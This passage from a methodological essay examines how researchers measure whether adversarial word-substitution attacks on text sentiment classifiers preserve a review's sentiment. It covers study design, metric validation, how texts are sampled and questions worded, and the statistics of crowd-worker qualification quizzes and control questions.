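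| HotFlip, strong | 22% | 57% | 27% | 15% |
| TYC, strong | 22% | 33% | 33% | 34% |

Workers gave unaltered reviews their reference label only 86% of the time, so the baseline for the three attacks is 86% rather than 100%. TextFooler comes closest, at 17 points below the baseline. It is also the only one that took its replacements from counter-fitted embeddings, while HotFlip and TYC used ordinary embeddings.

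When TYC ran in its strong setting, the workers' answers split almost exactly into thirds, as they would from random guessing. Its output makes this plausible. Xu and colleagues later printed several attacks' versions of a review that praised a business with the words "these guys were all awesome", and TYC's begins "relly tthe smushes gazebos slobbering americanised". A few emotional words, such as "wonderfuly", survive further on, and workers who want to give an answer may rely on them.

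HotFlip's weak setting failed differently, apparently turning many reviews into clear, readable texts that expressed the opposite opinion. It changed one word per review, and workers called the result natural in 62% of answers, not far below the 72% for unaltered reviews. They chose "cannot tell" for the sentiment in only 16% of answers but gave the opposite sentiment in 40%, the highest share in the table.

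### The charge of cheating

Xu and colleagues concluded from these results that the attacks "cheat" by flipping the sentiment of the review to fool the classifier. They warned that adding such texts to the classifier's training data might not make it any more robust.

HotFlip's weak setting fits this description well, and the mechanism is plausible. HotFlip searches for the single swap that most increases the classifier's error. Because the classifier relies heavily on words like "awesome", that swap would be replacing "awesome" with an unpleasant word.

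The charge is too simple for the other conditions. Under TYC's strong setting, workers answered "same" and "opposite" equally often, and "cannot tell" slightly more often than either. Texts like these have lost their sentiment rather than reversed it. They are also poor adversarial examples, but an attack designer would have to fix a different problem. For TextFooler, 21% of answers were "opposite", compared with 6% for unaltered reviews, so the attack itself probably accounts for about 15 percentage points. More than two thirds of the answers for TextFooler matched the original sentiment, and in those cases the classifier was wrong.

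Xu and colleagues conclude that the cheating is evident "especially" on this set of short Yelp reviews. They also ran the attacks on longer Yelp reviews and on movie reviews, but they report human results only for the short reviews, so those results can't be compared across datasets. They do give a reason to expect a difference, which is that restaurant reviews tend to state their verdict in one or two strong words, while movie reviews are more descriptive and their sentiment is more often ambiguous. A single replacement should therefore reverse the sentiment of a restaurant review more easily. But workers might find the sentiment of even an unaltered movie review harder to judge.

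### Does a stronger attack lose more sentiment?

Xu and colleagues write that all the methods trade sentiment preservation for better attacks. They then note, as an interesting aside, that for HotFlip and TextFooler agreement with the original sentiment rose as the attacks got stronger, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim.

Both statements can be true if the first compares altered reviews with unaltered ones. Every attack fell short of 86%, so each one's success came with some loss of sentiment. But a trade-off usually means that gaining more of one thing requires giving up more of the other, and the table doesn't support that. Between the weak and strong settings, "same sentiment" answers fell from 37% to 33% for TYC but rose from 44% to 57% for HotFlip. TextFooler has no weak setting, so it isn't evidence either way, and the aside is wrong to include it.

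Chance could explain HotFlip's 13-point rise and, even more easily, TYC's 4-point drop. With 50 texts per condition, each percentage has a standard error of up to 7 points, and the difference between two percentages has a standard error of up to 10 points.

The exact uncertainty depends on how many workers read each text and how often they agreed, and neither the 2020 paper nor the 2021 paper states either number. Several workers probably judged each text in the 2020 study, because one answer for each of 50 texts would produce only even percentages, and the table contains 57%, 37% and 33%. Using several workers would reduce the error from careless answers, but not the error from having picked only 50 texts.

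If the rise is real, it may come from which reviews the attack flips. Xu and colleagues describe HotFlip as stopping once the classifier's answer changes, so a review that flips after one replacement is a success in both settings, with the same altered text. These one-word cases make up all the successes in the weak setting but only about a fifth of those in the strong one. With the one-word cases at 44%, the remaining four fifths must be at about 60% for the overall figure to reach 57%.

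One-word changes might be the most likely to reverse a review's sentiment. The classifier is right about 97% of the time, so if replacing one word out of some 34 changes its answer, that word probably carried the opinion. Other reviews praise or complain in several places. HotFlip has to replace several words to change the classifier's answer on those, and a reader may still recognize the opinion from the words that remain. Sorting the workers' answers by the number of words changed would test whether reversals are more common when fewer words were changed.

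### Did the answers validate the metrics?

Xu and colleagues also used the answers to assess their automatic metrics. They found that USE similarity was generally consistent with the paraphrase answers, and that the acceptability score was a solid measure of fluency. BLEU seemed less useful to them because it gave high scores to HotFlip's poor paraphrases. The next table shows the metrics beside the answers. A less negative acceptability score is better.

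| Condition | BLEU | USE similarity | Acceptability | "Not a good paraphrase" | "Natural" | Same sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, strong | 0.89 | 0.84 | −2.9 | 19% | 74% | 69% |
| HotFlip, weak | 0.93 | 0.67 | −3.7 | 69% | 62% | 44% |
| HotFlip, strong | 0.80 | 0.38 | −7.8 | 81% | 48% | 57% |
| TYC, weak | 0.65 | 0.39 | −14.4 | 87% | 30% | 37% |
| TYC, strong | 0.41 | −0.08 | −20.7 | 91% | 28% | 33% |

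The automatic metrics rank the five conditions much as the workers did. Acceptability gives exactly the same order as the "natural" answers, and USE similarity matches the order of the paraphrase answers except for one near-tie. BLEU also reverses only one neighbouring pair, but that error is large. It ranks HotFlip's weak setting above TextFooler, although workers rejected 69% of that setting's outputs as paraphrases and 19% of TextFooler's.

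But five averages from three attacks are a weak test. TextFooler's texts are better than TYC's in most respects, so nearly any measure of quality will rank them correctly. In the last column, even acceptability, which isn't a measure of sentiment, puts the conditions in almost the right order for sentiment, with only the two HotFlip settings swapped. USE similarity does no better on paraphrases.

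The choice of attacks made the test even easier. Xu and colleagues had noticed that DeepFool sometimes got good scores for incoherent sentences, and they took this as a sign that the metrics might be brittle. In the strong setting, against a version of the classifier without word weights, DeepFool's texts had a BLEU score of 0.03, so they shared almost nothing with the originals. Their acceptability score was 0.5, meaning that the language model rated them slightly more natural than the real reviews. TextFooler scored −2.8 in the same setting. The fluency metric plainly failed on DeepFool's texts, but the workers didn't read any of them, so their judgments couldn't reveal the failure.

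TextFooler's similarity is also high partly because the attack enforces a minimum USE score. But the workers did judge 74% of its texts to be good paraphrases. Morris and colleagues got a less favourable result when they asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Xu and colleagues ran the attack at about a quarter of the success rate and asked a different question.

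Workers called TextFooler's texts good paraphrases in 74% of answers but gave them the original sentiment in only 69%, which is odd because a good paraphrase should keep the sentiment. Ordinary mistakes on the sentiment question could explain the gap, since workers missed the reference label in 14% of answers even for unaltered reviews.

None of this shows how well the metrics capture sentiment, which Xu and colleagues never meant them to cover. The study doesn't prove that similarity scores can replace asking workers about sentiment, or that they can't. The best evidence in the 2020 results that they can't comes from HotFlip. Its three metric scores all got worse between the weak and the strong setting while sentiment preservation seemed to improve, though that improvement could be chance.

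To find out whether a metric misses reversals, one has to set each text's score against the human verdict on that same text. Let $m(x')$ be the metric's score for an altered review. Pick at random one review whose sentiment people found preserved, $x'_{p}$, and one whose sentiment they did not, $x'_{n}$. The question is how often the preserved one scores higher:

$$A = P\big(m(x'_{p}) > m(x'_{n})\big)$$

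A perfect metric has $A = 1$ and a useless one has $A = 0.5$. Ties count as half. The texts compared must come from the same attack at the same strength. Otherwise, a metric could score well just by distinguishing TextFooler's texts from TYC's.

Xu and colleagues could have done this, since a program can score any text and workers had judged 50 per condition, but they published only averages. Those averages cover different sets of texts. The BLEU and acceptability averages are for all successful examples, probably around 1,000 in HotFlip's weak setting and nearly 5,000 in the strong one, while the workers read only 50 in each setting.

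Fifty texts would have given a rough answer. If people found the sentiment preserved in 28 of HotFlip's 50 strong-setting texts, there would be 28 × 22 = 616 pairs to compare, and an uninformative metric would score between about 0.34 and 0.66 in 95% of such samples. A score of 0.8 would therefore show that the metric is informative about sentiment, but telling a score of 0.6 from chance would take a few hundred texts per attack.

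### The 2021 repeat

A year later Xu and colleagues introduced another attack and tested it in much the same way. It is a grey-box attack, meaning that it needs access to the target classifier only while the attack itself is being trained. It is built around an auto-encoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. This network is trained to copy each review as closely as possible while lowering the classifier's confidence in the correct label. Once trained, it alters a review in 0.03 seconds, compared with about one second for TextFooler.

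Before using crowd workers, the researchers had two in-house annotators label a small sample from each of four variants of the generator. The classifier's accuracy was about 75% against all four.

| Variant | Same sentiment | Opposite | Unable to judge | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced training | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Label smoothing | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Smoothing and counter-fitting | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
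| Smoothing, counter-fitting and copying | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.86 |

Balanced training corrected an earlier version's tendency to attack almost entirely in one direction. With label smoothing, the generator alters a negative review to aim for a classifier output of 60% positive instead of 100%, which should discourage it from rewriting the review as praise. Counter-fitted embeddings make it less likely to pick antonyms. The copying step keeps most of the review unchanged and lets the generator rewrite only the words that the classifier weights most heavily.

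Agreement with the original sentiment rose from 0.12 to 0.68 because annotators could make sense of far more texts, with "unable to judge" falling from 0.80 to 0.30. The generator rarely reversed a review's sentiment in any variant, and "opposite" was never above 0.10. Label smoothing was meant to prevent reversals, but the variant that introduced it had slightly more of them than the one before. That variant also dropped balanced training, so the rise from 0.12 to 0.46 can't be attributed to smoothing alone.

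The paper doesn't give the sample size. All twelve shares are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with 50 judgments per variant. If that was the sample size, the last step, from 0.64 to 0.68, is a difference of two judgments.

Xu and colleagues then had crowd workers on Appen evaluate the final variant, together with HotFlip and TextFooler. They reused the strong setting from 2020 and added a stronger one that cut the classifier's accuracy to between 60% and 70%. As before, they used 25 successful examples per attack in each direction for each setting, with 50 unaltered reviews as the baseline, and asked the same three questions. Workers judged the naturalness and sentiment of single texts in one kind of assignment and compared pairs in another.

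On paraphrase and naturalness TextFooler came first and HotFlip last. On sentiment the new generator came first. The metrics had favoured TextFooler over the generator in both settings:

| Attack | Accuracy after attack | BLEU | USE similarity | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, strong | 73.6% | 0.89 | 0.84 | −2.9 |
| New generator, strong | 77.1% | 0.84 | 0.75 | −5.6 |
| TextFooler, stronger | 62.2% | 0.86 | 0.83 | −3.7 |
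| New generator, stronger | 66.5% | 0.80 | 0.67 | −7.3 |

TextFooler did better than the other attack on all of these scores and on human ratings of paraphrase and naturalness, but the other attack did better on sentiment. Xu and colleagues again concluded that USE similarity and acceptability had properly captured meaning and readability, and the order of the attacks on paraphrase and naturalness is consistent with that. The sentiment result is a stronger reason to ask about sentiment separately than anything in the 2020 results.

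The altered versions of the "awesome" review suggest how an attack can read worse and still keep the sentiment. TextFooler changed the phrase to "these guys were all magnificent", and the generator changed it to "these guys were all impresses". The second is ungrammatical but still clearly praise. Since both attacks preserved the sentiment here, the example doesn't explain why the generator did better overall.

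The generator had some advantages in this comparison. It fooled the classifier slightly less often than TextFooler in both settings, and its designers chose the final variant after checking how well it kept sentiment, while TextFooler was not selected this way. With 50 texts per attack and setting, a modest lead on the sentiment question could easily disappear in a second sample.

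## Choosing the texts and wording the question

Researchers who ask people about altered reviews must decide which reviews to show, what to ask, and which answer counts as the original sentiment. Some of these decisions can change the preservation rate by ten points or more. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) attributes much of the spread in published rates to the lack of "standard settings". It lists the instructions, the leniency of the evaluators, the platform and the dataset as causes, and says that treating all the compared attacks alike matters most.

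### Which altered texts to show

An attack that fails to fool the classifier may still produce an altered text. Including these texts would raise the preservation rate, because most of them keep their original sentiment. When an accurate classifier still labels an altered negative text as negative, the label is usually correct.

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) compared word substitutions made by people with those made by four algorithms, and reported results separately for successful and failed attacks. For BAE, one of the algorithms, readers found the sentiment preserved in 82% of successful attacks and 97% of failed ones. BAE succeeded on 43% of the reviews, so pooling the two groups would have given about 91%.

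The balance between positive and negative originals also affects the measured rate of preservation. Suppose readers tend to call garbled text negative. Altered texts that started out negative will look preserved more often, say 80% of the time against 50% for those that started out positive. A sample with equal numbers of each gives 65%. If nine tenths of an attack's successes come from negative reviews, a random sample gives 77%. Xu and colleagues took 25 texts in each direction, which stops such a bias from favouring one attack over another. Asthana and colleagues sampled at random, so their rates reflect whatever mixture each attack produced. Reporting the two directions separately would let readers calculate the rate for either kind of sample.

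Xu and colleagues also matched the strength of their attacks, whereas Mozes and colleagues used default settings, as did Dyrmishi and colleagues. Testing with default settings shows what someone gets by downloading an attack and running it, but it makes attacks harder to compare. In the tests by Mozes and colleagues, TextFooler fooled the classifier on 99% of the reviews, so its preservation rate covers nearly all of them. BAE's rate covers only the 43% on which it succeeded, and these may have been easier to attack without much damage. Comparing the two attacks only on reviews where both succeeded would remove this difference.

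Dyrmishi and colleagues wanted to know whether changing more words does more harm, so they sorted the altered texts into bins by the share of words changed, in steps of 5% up to 40%, and drew texts from every bin. The answers they collected were still unevenly spread across the bins. Two of the nine attacks never change more than 20% of the words. For the other seven, 31% of the answers concerned texts in the top bin, compared with the 12.5% expected from an even spread.

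Heavily altered texts are probably far more common in such a sample than in the attacks' normal output, and the researchers acknowledge that the real distribution may differ. This may have little effect on the sentiment results, because they found no correlation between the share of words changed and how often participants gave the reference label. If a study does find such a correlation, weighting each bin by its share of the attack's actual successes would correct the rate.

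Most studies also limit the length of the texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues set the limit at 50 words, and Xu and colleagues at 50 tokens. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) limited IMDb reviews to 100 words, though the average review has 229. Short texts are cheaper to judge, but they give readers less context when an attack replaces an important word. In one review used by Mozes and colleagues, TextFooler turned "one of the dullest movies" into "one of the neatest movies". The new phrase is praise on its own, but workers who read the whole review gave the review an average sentiment rating of 1.0, the most negative score possible.

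People also don't compare long texts carefully. Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, allowed IMDb reviews of up to 600 words. As a check, they asked workers on Mechanical Turk to rate the similarity of two identical texts from 1 to 5, where the correct answer was 5. News items, which average 43 words, scored 4.96, but movie reviews, which average 258 words, scored only 4.13. A similarity rating of 4 for an altered movie review would therefore be nearly as high as the rating for an unaltered one.

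### The altered text alone or beside the original

Someone reading an altered review normally won't have the original to compare it with. Showing workers only the altered text reproduces this situation and tests whether a new reader gets the right sentiment. Showing both versions tests whether the changes affected the meaning, which is useful to know, but seeing the original can distort workers' answers about sentiment.

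One reason is anchoring, the tendency of earlier information to pull later judgments towards it. A worker who has just read a clearly negative review may stick with "negative" for a garbled version of it that would baffle a new reader.

Some high agreement rates are hard to interpret because the same people judged both versions of a text. In *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization* (2020), 34 students and researchers labelled pairs of original and altered texts, and the two labels matched in 94% of cases. But people who have just labelled the original negative have a reason to label its near-copy negative too. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018), five evaluators received the original and altered texts in shuffled order. This reduces the problem, but an evaluator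 may still remember one version when reading the other.

Dyrmishi and colleagues prevented this by making sure that no participant had seen the original of an altered text before judging its sentiment. Another way is to split the workers into two groups. The first group reads the originals of half the reviews and the altered versions of the rest, and the second group gets the reverse.

When the question is about meaning, showing the original and altered texts side by side tends to make the attack look worse, because it draws attention to the changes. Alzantot and colleagues first asked 20 volunteers to label the sentiment of 100 altered reviews shown alone, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. The volunteers then rated pairs of original and altered reviews from 1 ("very similar") to 4 ("very different"). The average was 2.23, slightly on the similar side of the midpoint.

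*Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (2022) combines a side-by-side display with a question about sentiment. Volunteers saw the original text, its sentiment, and the altered text with the changes in bold, then judged whether any change flipped the sentiment of the part it modified. This question can be too strict, because a review that is still clearly negative overall fails if one phrase is reversed. It can also be too lenient. Replacing "awful" with an unrelated word like "gazebo" doesn't flip the sentiment, so the text could pass even if a new reader couldn't tell what the reviewer thought.

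Morris and colleagues warn against a ready-made Mechanical Turk form that asks how similar two sentences are, because people tend to call sentences similar when they share many words, even if the meanings differ. This favours attacks that replace only a few words. They instead asked whether the changes preserve the original meaning. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022), five annotators used a four-point scale of agreement with no neutral option, so anyone undecided had to take a side.

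The direction of the anchoring effect is fairly clear, but its size is less clear because none of these studies asked the same sentiment question about the same texts in both displays.

### Two options, three options or a scale

Alzantot and colleagues and Dyrmishi and colleagues let workers answer only "positive" or "negative". *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) describes the same two options, with three workers voting on each text. Workers who can't tell the sentiment then have to guess, and about half of their guesses will match the reference label. Xu and colleagues added "cannot tell", which separates unclear texts from reversed ones, but researchers still have to decide how to count the unclear texts.

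The answers in their 2020 study show how much depends on this. The table gives four rates, each calculated differently from the same answers. "Split evenly" imitates a forced choice by assuming that half of the "cannot tell" answers would have gone to each side.

| Texts | "Cannot tell" counts as not preserved | Split evenly | Left out | Counts as preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86% | 90% | 93% | 93% |
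| TextFooler, strong | 69% | 74% | 77% | 79% |
| HotFlip, weak | 44% | 52% | 52% | 60% |
| TYC, strong | 33% | 50% | 50% | 67% |

From the first column to the last, TYC's rate doubles, and HotFlip's weak setting goes from 11 points ahead of TYC to 7 points behind, because HotFlip often reversed the sentiment while TYC often destroyed it. So treating all attacks alike, as *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* recommends, doesn't by itself make a ranking reliable, because the ranking can still depend on which rule the researchers apply to every attack.

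The first column best fits the definition of a valid adversarial example, which requires that people still read the original sentiment in the altered text. The simplest safeguard is to publish the shares of all three answers so that anyone can compute the other columns.

The same question applies to the midpoint of a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Asthana and colleagues took the median of five workers' scores and required it to be above 3 for a positive review and below 3 for a negative one, so a median of exactly 3 counted as not preserved. Mozes and colleagues used the average score and left out 80 texts that averaged exactly 3.0. These rules correspond to the first and third columns of the table.

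The scale can also show that an attack has weakened a reviewer's opinion without reversing it, which a choice between "positive" and "negative" would hide. But a 3 may mean that the review is lukewarm, that it mixes praise and complaints, or that it makes no sense. A "cannot tell" option would at least separate out the nonsensical texts.

### Whose label counts as the original sentiment

Most studies take the reference label from the dataset. For Yelp reviews, this label comes from the star rating, so it reflects what the reviewer thought of the restaurant. Crowd workers see only the text. If a reviewer gives two stars but writes mostly about the good food, even careful readers will disagree with the label.

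A mixed review can be counted as having lost its sentiment even if the attack did not change how workers read it. Asthana and colleagues print a review, labelled negative, of a film that left the reviewer "touched and amused by several moments" but "dissatisfied with the movie as a whole". The Pruthi attack changed one letter, turning "nevertheless" into "neverthelwss", and the classifier switched to positive with 95.5% confidence. Suppose that five workers rate the altered review 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. A negative review counts as preserved only if its median rating is below 3, so this one, with a median of 3, counts as "not preserved". But the same workers might well have given the original the same scores. If so, the apparent loss of sentiment comes entirely from the reference label.

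Having workers label the original texts as well shows how often they disagree with the reference label even without an attack. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, participants gave unaltered texts their reference label 88.8% of the time. Meng and Wattenhofer found 92% agreement for their original movie reviews and 90% for the altered versions.

The baseline should preferably consist of the originals of the altered texts, as in Meng and Wattenhofer's study. Xu and colleagues used random reviews instead. Attacks probably succeed more easily on mixed reviews, where both the classifier and human readers are less certain. A random baseline may therefore be too high, so that ambiguity already present in the originals is attributed to the attack. If the matching originals are used, different workers need to rate the two versions to avoid anchoring.

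Researchers can instead use readers' judgment of the original as the reference label. This solves the problem of mixed reviews, since a 3 before and a 3 after count as no change, but it creates a problem when readers disagree with the dataset. If a review has a negative star label but readers find it positive both before and after the attack, a classifier that switches from negative to positive now agrees with the readers. The attack has preserved the sentiment but hasn't exposed an error. Researchers who use readers' labels should therefore drop originals on which readers and the dataset disagree. They may also have to drop neutral originals, for which neither of the classifier's two answers is clearly wrong.

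### Telling workers that a computer changed the text

Dyrmishi and colleagues told participants at the start that some texts were "computer-altered", meaning that a program had replaced some words with others. They didn't mention synonyms, and they avoided the term "adversarial examples" so they wouldn't confuse or influence people. For each text, participants gave the sentiment first and later said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it, so after the first text they knew to expect the question about alteration.

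Such a warning is called priming, because it affects how people approach what they read next. Participants called 21% of the unaltered texts computer-altered, and the warning may have caused some of these mistakes. Its effect on sentiment answers is harder to predict. Someone who expects replaced words may read "surprisingly sappy motorbike" as "surprisingly sappy ride", which would make the original sentiment easier to recover. But someone busy looking for replaced words may pay less attention to the reviewer's opinion.

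The 88.8% baseline suggests that the warning didn't stop participants from understanding normal reviews, but it doesn't show how the warning affected their reading of altered ones. Giving the warning to a random half of the participants would show that effect. Researchers who only want to avoid the problem can have separate groups rate sentiment and naturalness, as Mozes and colleagues did.

### Asking how close the two texts are

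Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, instead asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate how close two texts were, from 1 ("very close") to 5 ("very different"). Workers saw a "human-written" text beside its "computer-altered" version, with the changed words in colour. All the altered texts came from TextFooler, including 603 sentences from Rotten Tomatoes and 1,800 customer reviews from Trustpilot. For the Trustpilot reviews, the target classifier predicted the reviewer's gender, so those attacks weren't meant to change the apparent sentiment.

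The average closeness rating was 2.94 for the movie sentences and 2.82 for the Trustpilot reviews. Workers gave 42% of the movie pairs a 1 or 2 and 34% a 4 or 5. Earlier, people had rated the same movie sentences for suspiciousness without seeing the originals, and 69% of the sentences had scored 1 or 2, meaning they raised little suspicion. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.58, so they were related but far from interchangeable. Raters disagreed about closeness as much as they had about suspicion, so seeing the original didn't make people agree more.

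Workers can rate two sentences as far apart even when the sentiment is the same. One review said a film was "certainly no disaster" but not the one that "frida fans" had been looking for. TextFooler changed "certainly" to "visibly" and "frida" to "freda". The pair scored 5, the worst possible closeness rating, though the new version still expresses mild disappointment. A poor closeness rating is therefore weak evidence that an attack has reversed a review's sentiment.

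Tonni and colleagues also looked at which changes people disliked most. Trustpilot reviews in which TextFooler had altered a name, such as by changing "china" (the country) to "porcelain", received an average rating of 3.12. Wrong word forms and foreign words had no clear effect on the ratings. The three types of change together explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings, so other factors must account for most of what makes an altered text seem distant.

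The researchers then modified TextFooler to avoid all three types and reran it on the 449 Trustpilot reviews that had scored 4 or 5. Of these, 247 received better ratings. Some of this improvement would probably have occurred without the modification, because most of the original scores came from a single worker, and a text selected for one bad score will often do better with another rater. To separate this effect from that of the modification, the researchers would have needed new ratings of the old versions as well.

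## Qualification quizzes and control questions

Crowd workers are paid per answer, so they can earn more by clicking at random than by reading. In 2021 Xu and colleagues paid $0.06 for an assignment they expected to take 30 seconds, roughly the US minimum wage. Someone who clicked an answer every three seconds would earn ten times as much. Random answers also distort the result. If attentive workers would find the sentiment preserved in 90% of an attack's texts, but a fifth of all answers are random picks among "positive", "negative" and "cannot tell", the measured rate falls to 79%.

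### The rules in the 2020 and 2021 studies

Xu and colleagues used control questions to keep such workers out. The rules were almost the same in both studies:

1. The researchers set aside 10% of the sampled texts as controls and labelled these themselves.
2. Each worker started with a quiz of ten controls and needed at least eight correct answers to continue.
3. Workers who passed received pages of ten texts, one of which was a hidden control.
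4. Anyone whose accuracy on the controls fell below 80% had to stop.
5. No worker saw the same control twice (only the 2020 paper mentions this rule).

The last rule limits how much one person can do. Appen's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for the platform that took over Figure Eight, says that the quiz uses up control questions and that every later page needs a new one. The 2020 study had 250 altered reviews. If they formed a single job, 10% would be 25 controls, leaving 15 after the quiz. Each worker could then complete at most 15 pages, which would include 135 unchecked answers. Appen says that most jobs have 50 to 100 controls.

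Workers who fail the quiz get no pay and can't try again. If a worker later falls below the minimum, the platform disregards all the worker's answers, according to Appen's *Guide To Test Question Settings Quality Control*. It then collects replacements from workers who are still above the minimum.

### What a ten-question quiz filters

Suppose a worker has the same chance $p$ of matching the researchers' answer on every control, independently of the others. The chance of passing the quiz is

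$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=8}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{10-k}.$$

If the correct answer to every control is "positive" or "negative", this gives:

| Worker | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Guesses among all three answers | 0.3% |
| Guesses "positive" or "negative" | 5.5% |
| Right 70% of the time | 38% |
| Right 80% of the time | 68% |
| Right 90% of the time | 93% |

The quiz screens out most guessers. If a fifth of applicants guess between "positive" and "negative" and the rest are right 90% of the time, guessers make up about 1.4% of those who pass.

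The quiz is much worse at telling honest workers apart. Almost a third of workers who are right 80% of the time fail, although that is the accuracy the researchers asked for. The quiz may also have been harsher than the table suggests. Neither paper reports which questions the controls tested, and on this platform a worker who misses one part of a control fails the whole control, as Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* explains. If each control tested both sentiment and naturalness, a worker who was right 90% of the time on each would pass the quiz only 71% of the time.

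Longer quizzes depend less on luck. For *MultiProSE* (2025), a collection of Arabic texts labelled for sentiment and emotion, applicants took a 100-text exam with a pass mark of 70%. Someone who judged sentiment correctly 80% of the time would pass the sentiment part about 99% of the time, while someone guessing between two answers would almost never pass.

### Guessing after the quiz

A worker could also take the quiz seriously and then stop reading. Suppose someone scores ten out of ten and from then on picks "positive" or "negative" at random. After $n$ pages, the expected score is

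$$\frac{10 + n/2}{10 + n}.$$

This drops below 80% after the seventh page, when the worker has already given 63 unchecked answers. If the worker guesses among all three options, it drops below 80% after the fifth page, when they have given 45 unchecked answers.

These figures assume that each page has one control, that the platform checks the score after every page, and that quiz answers count towards the running score. The last assumption matters most, and it is probably right. Appen defines the score as accuracy on the controls a worker has seen in the job. This fits data from Su Lab (2015), a research group that ran a biomedical task when the platform was called CrowdFlower. Workers who took the six-question quiz and then completed 46 pages have scores based on all 52 controls. Starting the score from zero after the quiz would also be unworkable, because one mistake in the first four pages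 would put a worker below 80%, and about a third of workers who are right 90% of the time would make at least one.

Individual scores vary a lot around the expected score. About half of these two-way guessers fall below 80% by the seventh page, a quarter are still working after ten pages, and 8% get through all fifteen.

The platform disregards all of a removed worker's answers, so the 63 random answers don't stay in the data if the guesser is caught. A guesser who leaves early is a greater danger, because someone who guesses for five pages and then quits has a 69% chance of never falling below 80%, in which case all 45 unchecked answers stay in the data.

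The running score removes some careful workers. About 13% of workers who are right 90% of the time and pass the quiz fall below 80% within the next fifteen pages. Most of them started with eight out of ten, so a single mistake in the first four pages was enough to take them below 80%.

### Agreement with the researchers

The main weakness of these rules is that "accuracy" means agreement with the researchers. This hardly matters when a text's sentiment is clear, because anyone who reads it will give the same answer, so the control question mainly tests attention. But when the sentiment is doubtful, the question tests whether the worker reads the text the way the researchers do.

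Xu and colleagues appear to have taken their control questions from the altered reviews, many of which were hard to label. Much of TYC's output, for example, was close to gibberish. A researcher who knows that the original review was positive might label such a text positive, and a careful worker who answers "cannot tell" would then be marked wrong.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an attack clearly preserves the sentiment in 40% of its texts, clearly reverses it in 20% and leaves it doubtful in 40%. Half of careful readers label the doubtful texts with the original sentiment, and the other half answer "cannot tell". Without screening, the preservation rate is 60%.

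Suppose all the readers in this example are careful, and they also take a quiz in which four of the ten control questions are doubtful. If the researchers label those four with the original sentiment, the half of the readers who answer "cannot tell" score six out of ten and fail, and the rest produce a preservation rate of 80%. If the researchers label them "cannot tell", the other half fail and the rate is 40%.

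Real readers are less consistent than this, so the actual bias would be smaller, but the platform's feedback could add to it. By default, workers who miss a control see the correct answer and the researchers' reason for it. This helps when a task has rules to learn, but in a study of sentiment preservation it teaches workers to read like the researchers, when the study is meant to find out how other people read the texts. Appen recommends against running surveys on the platform because subjective answers bypass its quality controls.

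Xu and colleagues published neither the controls nor the number of workers who failed them, so how much this affected their results is unknown. In 2021 they were also comparing their own attack with two others, and their in-house test had shown that people often couldn't judge the texts from their own attack. If they labelled such texts with the original sentiment, this would have helped their attack more than one whose texts were usually clear. There is no sign that they favoured it deliberately, and a stricter reading of the unclear texts would have had the opposite effect.

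Some selection procedures make the problem worse. In *MultiProSE*, one author labelled the controls, and the three applicants with the highest scores became the annotators. They were presumably attentive, but their readings were also the closest to that author's.

*RiskCueBench* (2026), a dataset about early signs of danger in videos, required annotators to reach more than 98% agreement with experts on the category labels of 50 videos. Seven annotators remained. If each video had one label, a single mistake meant failing, and someone who was right 98% of the time would have a 36% chance of passing. Such a strict standard may make sense for videos with a definite right answer, but for reviews with unclear sentiment it would select workers who mostly share the experts' opinions.

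### Better controls

The simplest remedy is to use unaltered reviews with an obvious sentiment as controls. They test whether a worker is reading and has understood the task, without prescribing an answer for any altered text. Each page should also contain some ordinary unaltered reviews, so that the controls don't stand out among garbled texts. These ordinary reviews can also serve as the baseline. The controls should not count towards it, because workers are kept partly for answering them correctly.

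If researchers want altered texts among the controls, several people outside the project should label them without seeing the originals, and only texts on which nearly all of them agree should become controls. *Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?* (Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues, 2021) did something similar for questions about textual entailment. It used 36 questions that at least 90% of people had answered correctly, taken from a dataset in which 100 people had answered every question. Controls chosen this way are easy, so they again test mainly attention. This limitation is acceptable because a hard control would need a correct answer that the study hasn't yet established.

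Researchers can also accept more than one answer to a question. Appen suggests this for sentiment, where one person's "slightly positive" may be another's "highly positive". For an altered review whose sentiment is unclear, researchers could accept both the original sentiment and "cannot tell". Someone guessing among three options has a 0.3% chance of passing if each of the ten quiz questions has one accepted answer, about 3% if four of them have two, and 30% if all ten do. Most of the quiz should therefore still consist of clear texts.

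Workers can also help find bad controls. Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow* describes a newer version of the system in which workers can contest a control and researchers can see how many people missed it. If researchers decide a control is too ambiguous, they can disable it, and the platform corrects the scores of everyone who got it wrong. They can also hide the correct answers so that workers don't learn from them.

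Finally, researchers can calculate the preservation rate with and without the excluded workers. For people removed during the task, this requires no new data, because the platform's full report contains every judgment. People who failed the quiz never saw the real texts, so researchers would have to let a random sample of them continue to the task. If the two rates are close, the choice of controls can't have mattered much. If they differ, the excluded workers' answers should show whether they were guessing or consistently reading doubtful texts differently.

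### Other checks and how many workers they reject

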